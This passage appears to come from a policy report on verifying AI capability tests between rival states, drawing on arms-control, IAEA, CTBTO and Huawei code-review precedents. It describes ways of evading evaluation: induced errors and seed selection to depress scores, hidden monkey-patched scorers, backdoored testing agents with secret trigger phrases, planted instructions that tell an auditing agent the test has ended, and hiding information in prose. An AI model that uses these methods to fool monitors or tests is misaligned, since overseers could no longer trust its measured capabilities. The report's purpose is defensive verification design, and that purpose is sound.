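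START also had a small-scale procedure similar to random selection. Inspectors used satellite receivers supplied by the host to confirm that they were at the right missile silo. Beforehand, both sides measured the positions of four reference points near the airport with their own receivers and agreed on the coordinates. The host's two receivers then had to give the right position, to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, at two of those points, one chosen by each side. The head of the inspection team sealed both receivers in a case, the host's escort carried the case to the silo, and an inspector there picked one of the two receivers.

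Nobody took a receiver apart, and without teardowns the formula gives a host that has altered both receivers a 100% chance of success. The only safeguards were therefore the joint test and the seal. A receiver that worked properly near the airport but gave false readings near the silo would have passed. That risk was perhaps tolerable for confirming a location, but a monitor would be unwise to accept it for the result of an AI test.

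### Who supplies the instrument

Under START, which side supplied a piece of equipment depended on what that equipment could reveal or falsify. The inspecting side normally brought its own radiation detectors, but for some inspections the host's escorts took the readings while the inspectors watched. New START, the 2010 successor treaty, made the host responsible for photography. Its *Annex on Inspection Activities* specified a digital camera with at least 10 megapixels, of a "commercially available make and type".

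Commercial equipment is cheaper than a custom instrument, and either side can buy another one to study. But under Brotz's rule of last sole control, a camera counts as the host's once the host has had it alone. Brotz also doubts that any commercial product will be suitable for some treaties. The parties could instead divide the instrument between them. In *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, Benz and Tolk (2018) propose a design in which one party can provide a module that the other can still trust, even if the instrument contains complex programmable parts.

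| Supplier | Advantage | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Host | It knows what it is letting into its building | The monitor has to authenticate the equipment, often with little access |
| Monitor | It knows how the equipment should behave | The host has to look for hidden functions at every entry |
| Commercial maker | Both sides can buy and study other copies | The last party to hold the item alone could have altered it |
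| Both, by module | Each can provide the parts that worry it most | They have to trust each other's modules and the connections between them |

### Applying the procedure to software

The last-possession problem mostly does not apply to software. Each side can keep its own copy of the approved harness, study it in private for as long as it likes, and compare its hash with that of the other side's copy, so the two sides do not need to choose among ten copies at random. Joint design and the rules against black boxes and secret keys are still useful against flaws that both copies share.

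The parties would need rules for changing the tool, and New START offers a precedent. Under that treaty, an inspecting party could replace a listed item with the host's agreement. If the new item was identical, the inspecting party only had to name the maker and model. If it was not identical but had the same purpose and characteristics, the parties had to agree on it through diplomatic channels before delivery. If its purpose or characteristics differed, the question went to the treaty's commission. Software would fit this scheme poorly, because even a one-line correction produces a different hash and can change a score. The parties would have to decide which corrections the engineers could approve among themselves.

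Random selection is mainly useful for the computers. A hash of the harness gives no information about the chips that run it, and two servers of the same model may differ in ways not visible from outside. The harness and scorer could run on an ordinary machine, and a host could afford to offer ten of those and let the monitor take three away. The accelerators that run the model are harder to sample because they are expensive and the host will not let them leave once they have held the weights. The modular approach might also help here. Before anyone loads the model, the monitor could pick individual accelerator boards from the host's unused stock, send some to its own laboratory and watch the host's staff install the others.

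## IAEA shared equipment and the certification of test-ban monitoring stations

A testing installation that took months to approve would probably stay in the host's data centre between tests, where the host's staff would run and repair it. Random selection gives little protection after that, so the monitor would need other ways to trust equipment it seldom sees. Two international bodies already depend on such equipment. The IAEA shares measuring instruments with some of the nuclear plants it inspects, and the organisation set up to verify the nuclear test ban receives data from about 290 approved stations run by local institutions.

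### Joint use arrangements

The IAEA checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Large automated plants need expensive instruments built into the process areas, and the operator often needs the same measurements to run the plant. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) calls sharing these instruments "the only viable solution" if the IAEA is to meet its efficiency goals at such plants. The IAEA also has a legal reason to share, since its standard agreement with states requires it to make full use of the state's own accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication.

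A joint use arrangement is the formal agreement that governs a shared instrument. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) explains that the arrangement must include everyone who shares the equipment. Besides the IAEA, the parties may include the plant's operator, the state's nuclear regulator and a regional inspectorate such as Euratom. The IAEA's Deputy Director General for Safeguards must approve each arrangement.

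The IAEA will normally have authorised the type of instrument already. *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, by Haddal, DeLand and colleagues, describes the steps. Developers try out prototypes in working plants, and an independent party then looks for ways to defeat the design. Member states support much of this work through national programmes, and the reviewers must come from a different programme than the developers. The IAEA also runs each unattended system at its headquarters before installing it, typically for 90 days, because the system will have to work that long between inspectors' visits. Authorisation can take several years.

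Joint use requires a second vulnerability analysis, which examines the system as the parties will use it. An instrument that is secure on its own may reveal too much once the operator shares its data or cables. For example, Tolk and Zendel warn that if a motion sensor triggers an IAEA camera, the IAEA has to disguise the trigger signal, or the operator could learn how much movement sets off the camera.

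The finished instrument stays under IAEA or joint seals, and the operator may open it only when someone from the IAEA is present. The IAEA must approve and install every upgrade and software patch. If a shared instrument falls short of the requirements, the parties must agree on extra measures to compensate.

### The assumed adversary

According to *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008), the IAEA assumes for these reviews that the attacker is the plant's operator, supported by its state. Tolk and Zendel describe what such an attacker can do. It knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys, and it can probably obtain a copy to practise on. It may know of unpublished software flaws. If it damages an enclosure while breaking in, it can make an exact counterfeit. It can reach every cable outside the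 sealed enclosures and detect from electromagnetic emissions when the instrument is taking a measurement. It can also change what the instrument measures, without tampering with the instrument itself, by adding a radiation source or shielding.

The IAEA's partners often resent this assumption and ask, "Why don't you trust us?" Tolk and Zendel reply that such trust would in many cases let the partners alter the data. Only a directive from the IAEA's Director General could relax the assumption. Tolk and Zendel also don't accept a clean record as evidence of good faith. They write that if equipment lacks adequate protection, the only valid answer when asked whether anybody has tampered with it is "I don't know".

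For an AI test, the equivalent adversary is the host state working with its AI companies. It would not need to obtain a copy of the harness to practice on, because both sides would already have one. It could do the equivalent of shielding by loading a weaker model or slowing down the machines, neither of which would change the harness's code.

### Signing data at the sensor

A sensor's readings are easiest to falsify before they are signed. The IAEA therefore puts the sensor, the cables that carry raw readings and the signing key inside enclosures or conduits that reveal tampering. Electronics inside the enclosure digitize each reading and sign it. The signed reading can travel along an ordinary cable, because any later change would make the signature invalid. Tolk and colleagues note that in at least one installation, signed data cross the host country's network and are stored on its computers.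 Each record also needs a counter or a time stamp, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011). Without one, the host could replace today's reading with a genuine one from last week.

If the sensor belongs to the operator, the IAEA can take a copy of its data instead. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, built a device for this, the Enhanced Data Authentication System. It sits on the line between the operator's sensor and computer, as close to the sensor as possible. It copies the data byte by byte, signs and encrypts the copy, and sends it to the inspectors, while the original continues to the operator. The operator's computer therefore cannot edit what the inspectors receive. Finch and colleagues report a field test at Springfields, a nuclear fuel site in the United Kingdom.

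In an AI test, the closest thing to a sensor is the point where the model's reply leaves the inference engine. A small computer there could sign and number every reply before the host's own software handled it. A host that wanted to turn successes into timeouts would then have to remove signed replies from the record, and gaps in the numbering would reveal the removal. The signature would not show which model produced the replies, so attestation by the processors would have to establish that.

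Signing would also break MacArthur and colleagues' design rule against secret keys, because the signing key has to stay hidden from the host. Operators of civilian plants accept this, but a host guarding model weights might not want a sealed box sending out data that the host cannot read. The host could insist that the box sign the data but not encrypt them.

The IAEA also controls when the operator sees shared data. An operator that knew both the measured value and the instrument's accuracy could adjust its declarations to hide small thefts within the margin of error, so the IAEA withholds the data until the operator has made its declaration. Similarly, a host that could watch the score during an AI test could report a fault and ask to start again whenever the count approached 80 solved tasks.

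### When sharing costs more than it saves

Sharing equipment is supposed to save money, reduce inspectors' exposure to radiation and give the IAEA data it could not easily get with its own instruments. But Tolk and Zendel warn that authenticating a shared instrument can make it more expensive than a separate one.

Tolk and colleagues describe a system whose designers ran long cables from the sensors to the electronics that digitised the readings. Nobody enclosed the cables in tamper-indicating conduit during construction, so workers later had to fit several hundred metres of it, with sealed junction boxes, into the finished plant. Inspectors then had to keep checking the conduit and seals. Placing the electronics closer to the sensors would have avoided much of this work.

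Joint use also inconveniences the operator. If a sealed instrument fails, the operator has to wait for the IAEA to repair it, and may have to wait for data from its own plant. Tolk and colleagues suggest that joint use may be unsuitable if the delay causes serious problems.

If a monitor shared an AI company's existing test harness instead of developing another, the company would need permission to fix bugs in its own tool. But software, unlike a plant's built-in instruments, costs almost nothing to copy, so the company could keep one version for itself and leave a frozen one for the monitor. The parties would still have to share the accelerators, which are the expensive part.

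### How PS47 won approval

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It is not yet in force. By August 2025, only 35 of the 44 states that must ratify it had done so, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). The CTBTO, the treaty's organisation, is for now a preparatory commission with a technical secretariat in Vienna, but it is already building and running a planned network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The stations detect shock waves in the ground, sea and air, or sample the air for radioactive material. The secretariat must certify each station individually.

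*Certification of U.S. International Monitoring System Stations*, by Herrington, Rembold and colleagues, describes how Sandia prepared American stations for approval around 2000. It reports that Sandia used these methods successfully for PS47, a seismic station at Mina, Nevada, which CTBTO's *Station Profiles* lists as certified.

The station's operator first had to supply maps, circuit diagrams, software commands, an inventory, repair procedures and a description of the staff's experience. Sandia compared these documents with checklists drawn from the secretariat's manuals, and it had to keep revising the checklists because the manuals kept changing.

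Sandia also had methods for testing each component. To check a seismometer, engineers put it beside a calibrated one and compared the two signals. They fed a known voltage into the digitiser, which turns the signal into numbers, and compared its clock with satellite time. Then they tested the station as a whole. For PS47, Sandia received the station's data through the US national data centre and checked how much arrived, whether the station reported its own condition correctly and whether the signatures were valid.

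Some stations had to run for at least three months under observation before certification. If the operator changed the configuration during that time, the evaluation could take longer.

Sandia then held a mock inspection. Its engineers checked the equipment against the diagrams and ran the tests that the secretariat specified, such as a power failure, a reboot, the loss of the satellite clock and a remote change of signing key. They also checked whether the station stored its data during a break in communications and sent it afterwards. Once the operator had corrected any faults, the United States sent a certification manual to Vienna, and the secretariat's team made its own visit and could ask for further tests.

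After the visit, the team could raise issues in four classes: actions required before certification, strong recommendations, requests for more information, and corrections to documents. The United States replied in writing, and discussion continued until the team was satisfied. The team then recommended approval to a separate certification group, which made the decision. Similar classes would help two states approving an AI test, because an error in a manual would not have to delay approval as a faulty scorer would.

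The host did much of this testing itself, since Sandia works for the US government. The IAEA would be unlikely to let a potential adversary do so much, but the test-ban network has another safeguard. CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* notes that more than one type of station may detect the same event, so a state that falsified data from a station on its own territory could still be exposed by stations abroad. No outside sensor can measure what an AI model did inside a data centre, so the monitor of an AI test would need to be as suspicious of the host as the IAEA is.

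### Commands and missing specifications

Each station adds a digital signature to its data, and devices on the equipment enclosures detect tampering. The station also receives instructions, for example to calibrate a sensor or change a key, and uses command authentication to confirm who sent an instruction before carrying it out. The IAEA requires the same protection for its remotely controlled equipment, because control messages can change how often a sensor takes readings or update its software. A harness would need it too, because an unsigned command that shortened the time limit would falsify the score even if every reply carried a valid signature.

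At first, station operators had trouble getting authentication right. Herrington and colleagues partly blame the secretariat, which had not made detailed specifications available to operators or equipment manufacturers. Sandia helped clarify the requirements by demonstrating the technology in several station layouts, and suitable devices eventually came on the market. Sandia then formally tested some of these devices in a simulated station, covering physical security, intrusion alarms, key changes and software.

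Tolk and Zendel warn that adding authentication to a finished design is expensive and may be impossible. The parties to an AI agreement should therefore agree on the signature format and how to handle keys before anyone builds a harness.

### Certified stations and revalidation

The first stations were certified in 2000, and the total, including laboratories, reached 300 in 2019, according to *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 of the 321 stations and 14 of the 16 laboratories as certified at the end of 2025. Station IS54 in Antarctica has since been certified, bringing the number of stations to at least 294 if none has lost its certificate. Engineers installed it in February 2026, and it began sending data in March. It was certified on 5 October, about eight months after installation,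 according to Alaska Native News' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*.

Certification does not guarantee that a station keeps working. Certified primary seismic stations supplied an average of 87.82% of their expected data in 2024. A monitor could tolerate such gaps in a network that runs all year, but the same rate in a single AI test of 400 tasks would leave about 49 without a result.

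When equipment changes, the CTBTO may have to review a station's certificate, a process it calls revalidation. It does so after any change that "significantly affects" the station's response to signals, its ability to detect them, or the availability or quality of its data. After 25 years, the organisation approves many more changes than new stations. In 2025, it certified one new station and revalidated ten stations and one system for detecting radioactive gas. It also worked on 62 projects to replace ageing equipment at certified facilities, which also require revalidation.

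The CTBTO tests each new version of the program that collects and sends station data, then installs it only on newly deployed computers. Computers already in use keep their existing version, so several versions are in use at once. The CTBTO is trying to reduce their number.

The CTBTO treats the software that interprets the data separately from the stations that collect it. In 2025, a working group of the member states approved NET-VISA, a machine-learning program, as the new starting point for the analysts who review possible explosions. The change did not alter the stations, and the CTBTO keeps about 30 years of data that analysts can reprocess with newer methods. If an AI agreement also kept the scorer separate from the part of the harness that records replies, the parties could correct the scorer and apply it to old transcripts without repeating the test. The host would have to agree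 to preserve those transcripts, at least on its own territory.

### Approving the installation as well as the design

The IAEA authorises a type of instrument and then examines how the parties will use it at a particular plant. The CTBTO started by certifying individual stations and is only now developing type approval, which would cover a model of equipment wherever it is installed. An AI agreement would need both kinds of approval, of the design and of each installation. Reviewers who looked only at the design might never have found the misconfigured environment that gave Anthropic's Claude models internet access.

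Before a real test, a joint team could run its own version of Sandia's mock inspection in the host's data centre. The team could crash the practice server, cut the power halfway through an attempt, try to reach the internet from the sandbox, and feed the harness recorded attempts with a known number of passes. It could then run the installation for several weeks on a model that both sides already have.

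The parties would also have to list the changes that require a new approval. No agreement contains such a list for AI tests, but the CTBTO's rule is a possible model.

| Change | What it could affect | What the parties might repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, time limit or token limit | The score | Approval of the settings and a trial run |
| Scorer or answer parsing | Which attempts count as passes | Code review and rescoring of stored attempts |
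| Task set | The difficulty and meaning of the limit | Review of the new tasks by both sides |
| Inference engine or driver | The model's speed and replies | Trial run on a model that both sides possess |
| Server or accelerator | Speed, hidden storage or transmitters | Inspection of the part and site tests |
| Sandbox or network | Containment and outside help | Vulnerability analysis and attempts to escape |
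| Signing key or log storage | The authenticity of the record | Tests of signatures, seals and key changes |
| A more capable model under test | The model's ability to cheat or escape | New attacks on the sandbox and scorer |

It is hard to decide which changes are significant. Engineers can measure how a new seismometer alters a station, but it is harder to predict how a one-line correction will alter a harness. The IAEA's rule is safer for software because it requires approval of every change and bases the need for a new vulnerability review on the scope of the change. Haddal and colleagues go further and recommend a new review after any modification. For an AI stack, this could delay urgent security patches and leave the system vulnerable in the meantime.

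The IAEA can sometimes install patches remotely if the operator allows it. A host would probably refuse to let a foreign inspectorate connect to machines that hold its model's weights, so each patch might require a visit.

### Where the analogy fails

A seismometer measures ground movement, and the specification for a good one changes slowly. The CTBTO works with the International Bureau of Weights and Measures to tie its stations' readings to standard units, and operators calibrate seismic stations every year. No standard unit exists for skill at computer intrusion. The parties could test a model they both possess to check whether the harness still gives the same score as last year, but not whether the tasks still measure the danger that worried them.

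Tasks also go out of date quickly, as models improve or are trained on them. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after about five months, which is less than the time between IS54's installation and its certification. A process as slow as the IAEA's could take years to authorise a set of tasks, which by then might no longer test anything useful. The parties could certify the harness and installation for longer and approve new tasks more often, but they would have to agree each time that the new tasks were as hard as the old ones. If the new tasks were harder, a more dangerous model would pass under the same 20% limit.

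The CTBTO also gives its data to every state that has signed the treaty, so any of them can check its conclusions. Seismic records reveal little that a host needs to hide, but both sides have reason to keep the transcripts of an AI test secret. Few outsiders could therefore check a disputed AI result the way a foreign seismologist can check a suspected explosion.

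## Reviewing source code and testing agents

Few outsiders could check a disputed result, so both states would want to settle as many doubts as possible before the test. The most direct way is to read the program. In a joint code review, experts from the host and the monitor examine the same source code, the text that programmers write, for anything that could falsify a score or leak secrets. Testing agents are harder to review because their behavior depends mostly on their weights, which nobody can read the way they read source code.

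### What the reviewers would examine

Reviewers would have to read software such as the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, an open-source framework for testing language models. It has components for writing prompts, giving a model tools, holding long conversations with it and having one model grade another. The institute released it in May 2024 and uses it for many of its own tests of leading models, according to its *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*.

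The number of packages that the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect depends on is a better guide to the work of reviewing it than the size of its repository, which was 136 megabytes in August 2025 but included the history of old versions. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), the listing for the version of 26 September, names 41 packages that Inspect needs, and many of those need others. The institute had released 93 versions since the start of the year, about one every three days. If two delegations took a month to review one version, they would finish about ten versions behind.

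Reviewers would look for leaks by following each kind of data, such as the model's replies, from where it enters the program to every place the program stores or sends it. Three of Inspect's 41 packages connect to Amazon's cloud storage, one makes web requests, and two run a web server. These packages have ordinary uses, such as storing logs or showing them in a browser, but a host would not want them on a machine near its weights. Another package, tiktoken, counts tokens and normally downloads its vocabulary files from the internet when a program first uses it. Reviewers who searched only Inspect's own code for network calls would miss this download. Removing the packages that the test doesn't need would be safer than reading them all.

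The scorer is much shorter, but reviewers can judge it only against a written rule that the two governments have agreed.

The host could exploit error handling to make a model appear less capable. Inspect uses a package called Tenacity to repeat operations that fail, which is useful when a connection drops. But the host runs the machines and could cause an error whenever the model was about to succeed. If the harness then restarted the task, the model would get another chance to fail. Reviewers would have to check what counts as an error, how many times the harness tries again and whether abandoned attempts stay in the record.

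They would also have to check where the random numbers come from. A harness may use them to choose tasks, and an inference engine uses them to vary the model's replies. Programs usually calculate them from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Suppose the model in the invented example solves 90 of the 400 tasks on average. If the tasks were independent, it would solve 80 or fewer, and so appear to comply, in about 13% of runs. A host that could secretly try ten seeds and choose which run to submit would have about a 75% chance of getting at least one run that appears to comply.

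The parties can prevent this by choosing the seed together. Each side picks a secret number and sends the other its hash. Once both hashes arrive, the two sides reveal their numbers and combine them into the seed. The hashes stop either side from changing its number after seeing the other's, so neither controls the seed. The harness must also record every run anyone starts, or the host could still discard the ones it disliked.

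### The Huawei centre in Banbury

The closest precedent for such a review is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, England. British telephone and broadband companies used equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, and the government wanted to manage the risk. Huawei opened the centre in November 2010 under an arrangement with the government. Huawei owned the centre and supplied the source code, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) decided which products mattered and approved the programme of work.

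From 2014, the centre had an oversight board, chaired by the head of the NCSC with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) describes safeguards for both sides. Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, which typically took six months to obtain. When the centre moved to a new building in 2018, British security teams checked that it was secure enough, and Huawei's headquarters separately approved it to hold all the company's source code. Ernst & Young, an accountancy firm, audited the centre's independence from Huawei every year and found no major problems.

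The board agreed unanimously on all its reports, even the severe ones, so a Huawei executive on the board repeatedly accepted findings that embarrassed the company. Two states might also agree on a list of faults in a tool, though neither would have Huawei's commercial reason to cooperate.

The centre's greatest difficulty was showing that it had read the right code. Manufacturers turn source code into a binary, the file that a machine runs, and reviewing the source reveals little about a binary built from different code. The centre first tried to match the two in 2011 and failed, because staff at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for the features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017. The HCSEC Oversight Board's 2018 report notes that all the new packages contained more code. The centre's experts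 had therefore spent about six years reviewing incomplete programs.

Although the centre had all the code, the board's 2019 report concluded that it was "not possible to be confident" that the centre had examined the code running in British networks. The board blamed Huawei's disorderly build process, which used outdated tools and left remnants of earlier builds on the machines. By early 2018, the centre and Huawei had repeatably rebuilt one of four pilot products from its source, but no British operator could use that version because it depended on other software that did not suit their networks.

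The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reported a match for eight product builds, eight years after the first attempt. It described the work as "a bespoke project" and doubted that Huawei could sustain it. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) again gave the number as eight and noted that Huawei had promised to extend the match to every official release for British carriers from December 2020.

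### What the centre found in the code

The centre was good at finding faults. In 2018, with 38 staff, it completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions, plus 304 partial copies. A later version had only six complete copies but still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

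Huawei's own rules required programmers to use safe functions for copying data in memory. In some places the code appeared to do so, but a line elsewhere redefined the safe function's name to call an unsafe one. A reviewer who read only the part that did the copying would have approved it. The board wrote that such lines made an auditor's job "exceptionally hard" and that some developers might be actively hiding bad practice.

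Inspect is written in Python, which allows a similar trick. One package can replace another's functions while the program is running, so a scorer that looks correct in its own file may behave differently because of one of its dependencies. Reviewers would have to examine the scorer and everything the harness loads with it.

The NCSC attributed the faults to poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. It still offered only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risk. Even that assurance depended on the centre's detailed knowledge of the defects in equipment already in use, and the NCSC expected new products to be harder to manage. Huawei also kept several versions of the same product. In 2019, four British operators used five versions of its 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. Two states could avoid this repeated work by agreeing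 to run a single version of the harness everywhere.

Agreeing on what to do with a newly discovered flaw would be harder. The centre normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could delay giving Huawei the details while British operators protected their networks, as it did in 2019. In a joint review, a state that found a flaw in the shared tool might keep it secret to exploit it at the next inspection. The parties could promise to disclose everything they found, but neither would know whether the other had kept the promise.

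Relations between governments eventually mattered more than the technical work. The United States placed Huawei under trade restrictions in May 2019, which delayed some of the centre's purchases of analysis tools. The centre moved to a separate company in November 2020 to avoid the restrictions. Huawei began replacing American components, and the NCSC feared that it could no longer give sufficient assurance about some products. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) announced that 35 operators had received legal notices requiring them to remove Huawei's technology from Britain's public 5G networks by the end of 2027. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* reported that the board's annual report had not been published since 2021, and that it was unclear whether anyone still wrote one.

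### Source-viewing centres

Some companies let foreign governments read their code without setting up a permanent team of reviewers. Microsoft has done so since 2003 through its Government Security Program, and later opened Transparency Centers in several countries, including China. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, opened a similar centre in Zurich in 2018, after the US government ordered federal agencies to remove its products. Kaspersky also lets visitors compile the code and compare the result with the released product, a step that took years at the Banbury centre.

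Reviewers mainly just visit these centres, where the company controls the premises and the equipment. The Banbury reviewers had their own tools and test networks and could return to the same product year after year. A short visit is enough to check that a particular function exists, but it is unlikely to reveal a fault deliberately hidden in millions of lines of code.

The US Commerce Department banned sales of Kaspersky's software in June 2024, despite the company's openness. It did so partly because Kaspersky was subject to Russian law and could alter its products through updates. Reviewing the current code could not remove either concern. Updates would be less of a concern for a treaty harness, since any update would change the agreed hash.

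The harness can be public, so neither side would need a viewing centre to read it. The host's inference engine is a better candidate for one, since the host may want to keep its methods secret. The monitor's experts could read the code in a building approved by both sides, as in Banbury, and leave without a copy. A viewing centre is harder to use for the task set, because a host official who read the tasks could describe them to the model's developer.

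### What reviewers miss

Huawei's code was hard to review because it was so disorderly, but a saboteur can also hide a fault in a short, tidy program. The Underhanded C Contest invites programmers to do this in the programming language C, and in 2015 it partnered with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. In *The 2015 Challenge* (Underhanded C Contest, 2015), two imaginary countries have signed a disarmament treaty, and inspectors check that each warhead contains nuclear material.

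Entrants in the 2015 Underhanded C Contest had to write the part of the inspection software that compares a scanner's readings with a reference and returns 1 for a match or 0 otherwise, and to hide in it a way for a country to pass the inspection with a fake warhead (The Register, *Winning Underhand C Contest code silently tricks nuke inspectors*, 2016). The program also had to survive a code review, and its author had to be able to explain the fault away as a bug, according to *Faking Fissile Material*, Åkesson's account of his winning entry. Craver (2016), in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*, counted more than 40 entries, "all of high quality".

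Linus Åkesson's program relied on two files that each looked correct on their own but interpreted the name of a number type differently. One file passed long numbers to the other, which misread them as short ones.

The contest did not measure how often reviewers catch such faults, because the judges knew that every entry contained one. C also makes this trick easier than Python does. But the task was very similar to scoring an AI test. Dozens of people working for a small prize produced plausible sabotage, and a state would have more time and better programmers.

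AI models now help find vulnerabilities in source code. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran in August 2025, automated systems found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 43, and they found 18 others that had not been planted. In early 2026, Anthropic and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Firefox is among the most heavily tested programs in the world, so human reviewers had probably missed many of these vulnerabilities for years.

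These results are promising for joint review, particularly because each delegation can run its own model on the shared code without trusting the other's. But a saboteur needs only one fault to go undetected, and the systems in DARPA's final missed nine. Many of the flaws that AI finds are memory errors, which a tool can confirm by making the program crash. A scorer that ignores correct answers after the thirtieth minute would not crash, and a model could recognise the fault only if it were given the terms the parties had agreed. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem the related task of checking the code that runs on AI chips when somebody may have deliberately obscured what it does.

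### Why reading an agent's weights doesn't help

Reviewers can read a testing agent's ordinary code, its instructions and the list of tools it may use, which together may total a few thousand lines. The agent's weights are billions of numbers that no programmer wrote, and reviewers cannot find a line among them that specifies when the agent will give up.

Whoever trained the agent could have exploited this by planting a backdoor, a hidden response to a secret signal. For example, the agent might test most models thoroughly but stop probing whenever a model used a certain unusual phrase. A host that knew the phrase could train its own model to use it. Ordinary trials would not reveal the backdoor unless they happened to include the phrase.

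*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. The paper studied classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, for example by marking loan applications as approved or rejected. A malicious trainer keeps a secret key and can use it to alter almost any input slightly so that the model gives the answer the trainer wants. The paper's two main results differ in what the inspector is allowed to see.

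If the inspector can only submit inputs and read the answers, a trainer can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier. The method hides a check for a digital signature inside the model. When part of the input contains a valid signature for the rest, the model changes its answer. Without the secret key, an inspector cannot in practice find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption that most modern computer security also relies on. An inspector who could examine the model's internals might notice the signature check.

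The other result covers an inspector who has everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of model trained with random Fourier features, in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the last layer. To plant the backdoor, the trainer draws the random numbers from a subtly different distribution that depends on the secret key. The proof assumes that continuous learning with errors, a mathematical problem related to those behind some newer forms of encryption, is too hard to solve efficiently. If it is, no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honest one noticeably better than guessing.

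The theorem rules out a general method of inspection that would work for every model, so the parties can't promise each other that experts with full access to an agent's weights will find any backdoor it contains. It does not prove that large language models contain such backdoors, or that every backdoor in one is undetectable. Language models are far more complicated than the models in the second result, and their trainers do not simply pick a layer at random.

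The second construction also depends on the trainer controlling the random numbers. If the host and monitor supplied them jointly and repeated the training to check it, that attack would fail. This is feasible for a small model but expensive for an agent capable of testing the best models, and it would not protect against poisoned training data.

### What the parties can agree about an agent

The two sides can still limit what an agent does without being able to explain its behavior. They can start by recording a hash of its weights, so they can check that the agent used in the inspection is the one they tested beforehand. They would also have to fix the settings that control how it chooses its words. The hash doesn't remove any backdoor in the weights, and the same weights can still give different replies from one run to the next.

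Frozen prompts are easier to judge, because both delegations can argue over every sentence. Changing "stop after three refusals" to "stop after thirty refusals", for example, would produce a very different test. But the agent also reads whatever the tested model writes, and the parties can't approve that text in advance. A host could train its model to write a message such as "the inspectors have ended this test", and the agent might obey it even if it has no backdoor.

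A list of permitted tools limits the damage an agent can do. In the intrusion test, the agent might need only to send the model a message, restart the practice server and record that an attempt has ended. Ordinary code outside the agent would reject everything else. A short list of narrow tools works much better than a single powerful one, since an agent that can run any command can do almost anything the computer can. But even a message to the model can carry hidden information, which reviewers would struggle to recognise in normal-looking prose.

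Cutting the agent off from the network stops it from sending secrets home directly or receiving new orders. This protects the host only if the isolation works, and the 2026 incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI showed that experienced developers sometimes get it wrong. The agent's final report also has to leave the machine, and if the report may contain free text, a dishonest agent could hide part of what it has learned in the wording.

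Trials can show whether the agent does its job well. The parties would train a set of models with known properties, such as a skill that appears only when someone asks in a certain way, and mix them with ordinary models. Each side should prepare some of the models without telling the other which are which. If the agent found the hidden skill in all 30 models that had it, the parties could be 95% confident that it would find the skill in at least 90% of similar models.

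Anthropic has tried this with its own auditing agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reported that an agent searching for the hidden goal of a specially trained model found it in 13% of runs, and in 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many runs. Current agents would probably do better, but the parties would need figures for the agent they meant to use. The models in any such trial would also differ from the ones the agent would later test. A skill that engineers planted may be easier to find than one that a developer has taken care to hide, and the trial models would not contain a saboteur's secret phrase.

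The parties should also use ordinary code for scoring wherever they can. If the agent draws out the model's abilities and a short program checks for the secret phrase, the agent can't turn a failure into a pass by describing it generously. An agent good at hacking could still find the phrase itself and pass it to the model, so the agent should be able to restart the practice server but have no other access to it. With those precautions, a faulty or disloyal agent would mostly make the score too low, by failing to draw out the model's full abilities.

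That is the monitor's fear, not the host's, which suggests that the monitor should supply the agent. It has little reason to weaken its own tool, and the host could rely on the tool list, the isolation and a numerical result to prevent leaks. But the host would have to waive the rule against black boxes, and the monitor would hesitate to bring its most capable model into a rival's data centre, where the host might copy it. The monitor would probably choose an older or openly published model, which might not be skilled enough to test the host's best one.

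For tasks that code cannot score, such as writing a research plan, each side could supply its own AI scorer. The parties could accept a result when both scorers agreed and send the rest to a panel of experts from both countries. However, two scorers trained on similar data could make the same mistake, and the panel might divide along national lines.

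## Reproducible builds and diverse double-compiling

A compiler, the program that turns source code into a binary, often runs on a machine that the reviewers never see. The binary may fail to match the source because the build process is disorderly, as Huawei's was, or because an attacker has interfered with it, as happened at SolarWinds.

### The SolarWinds compromise

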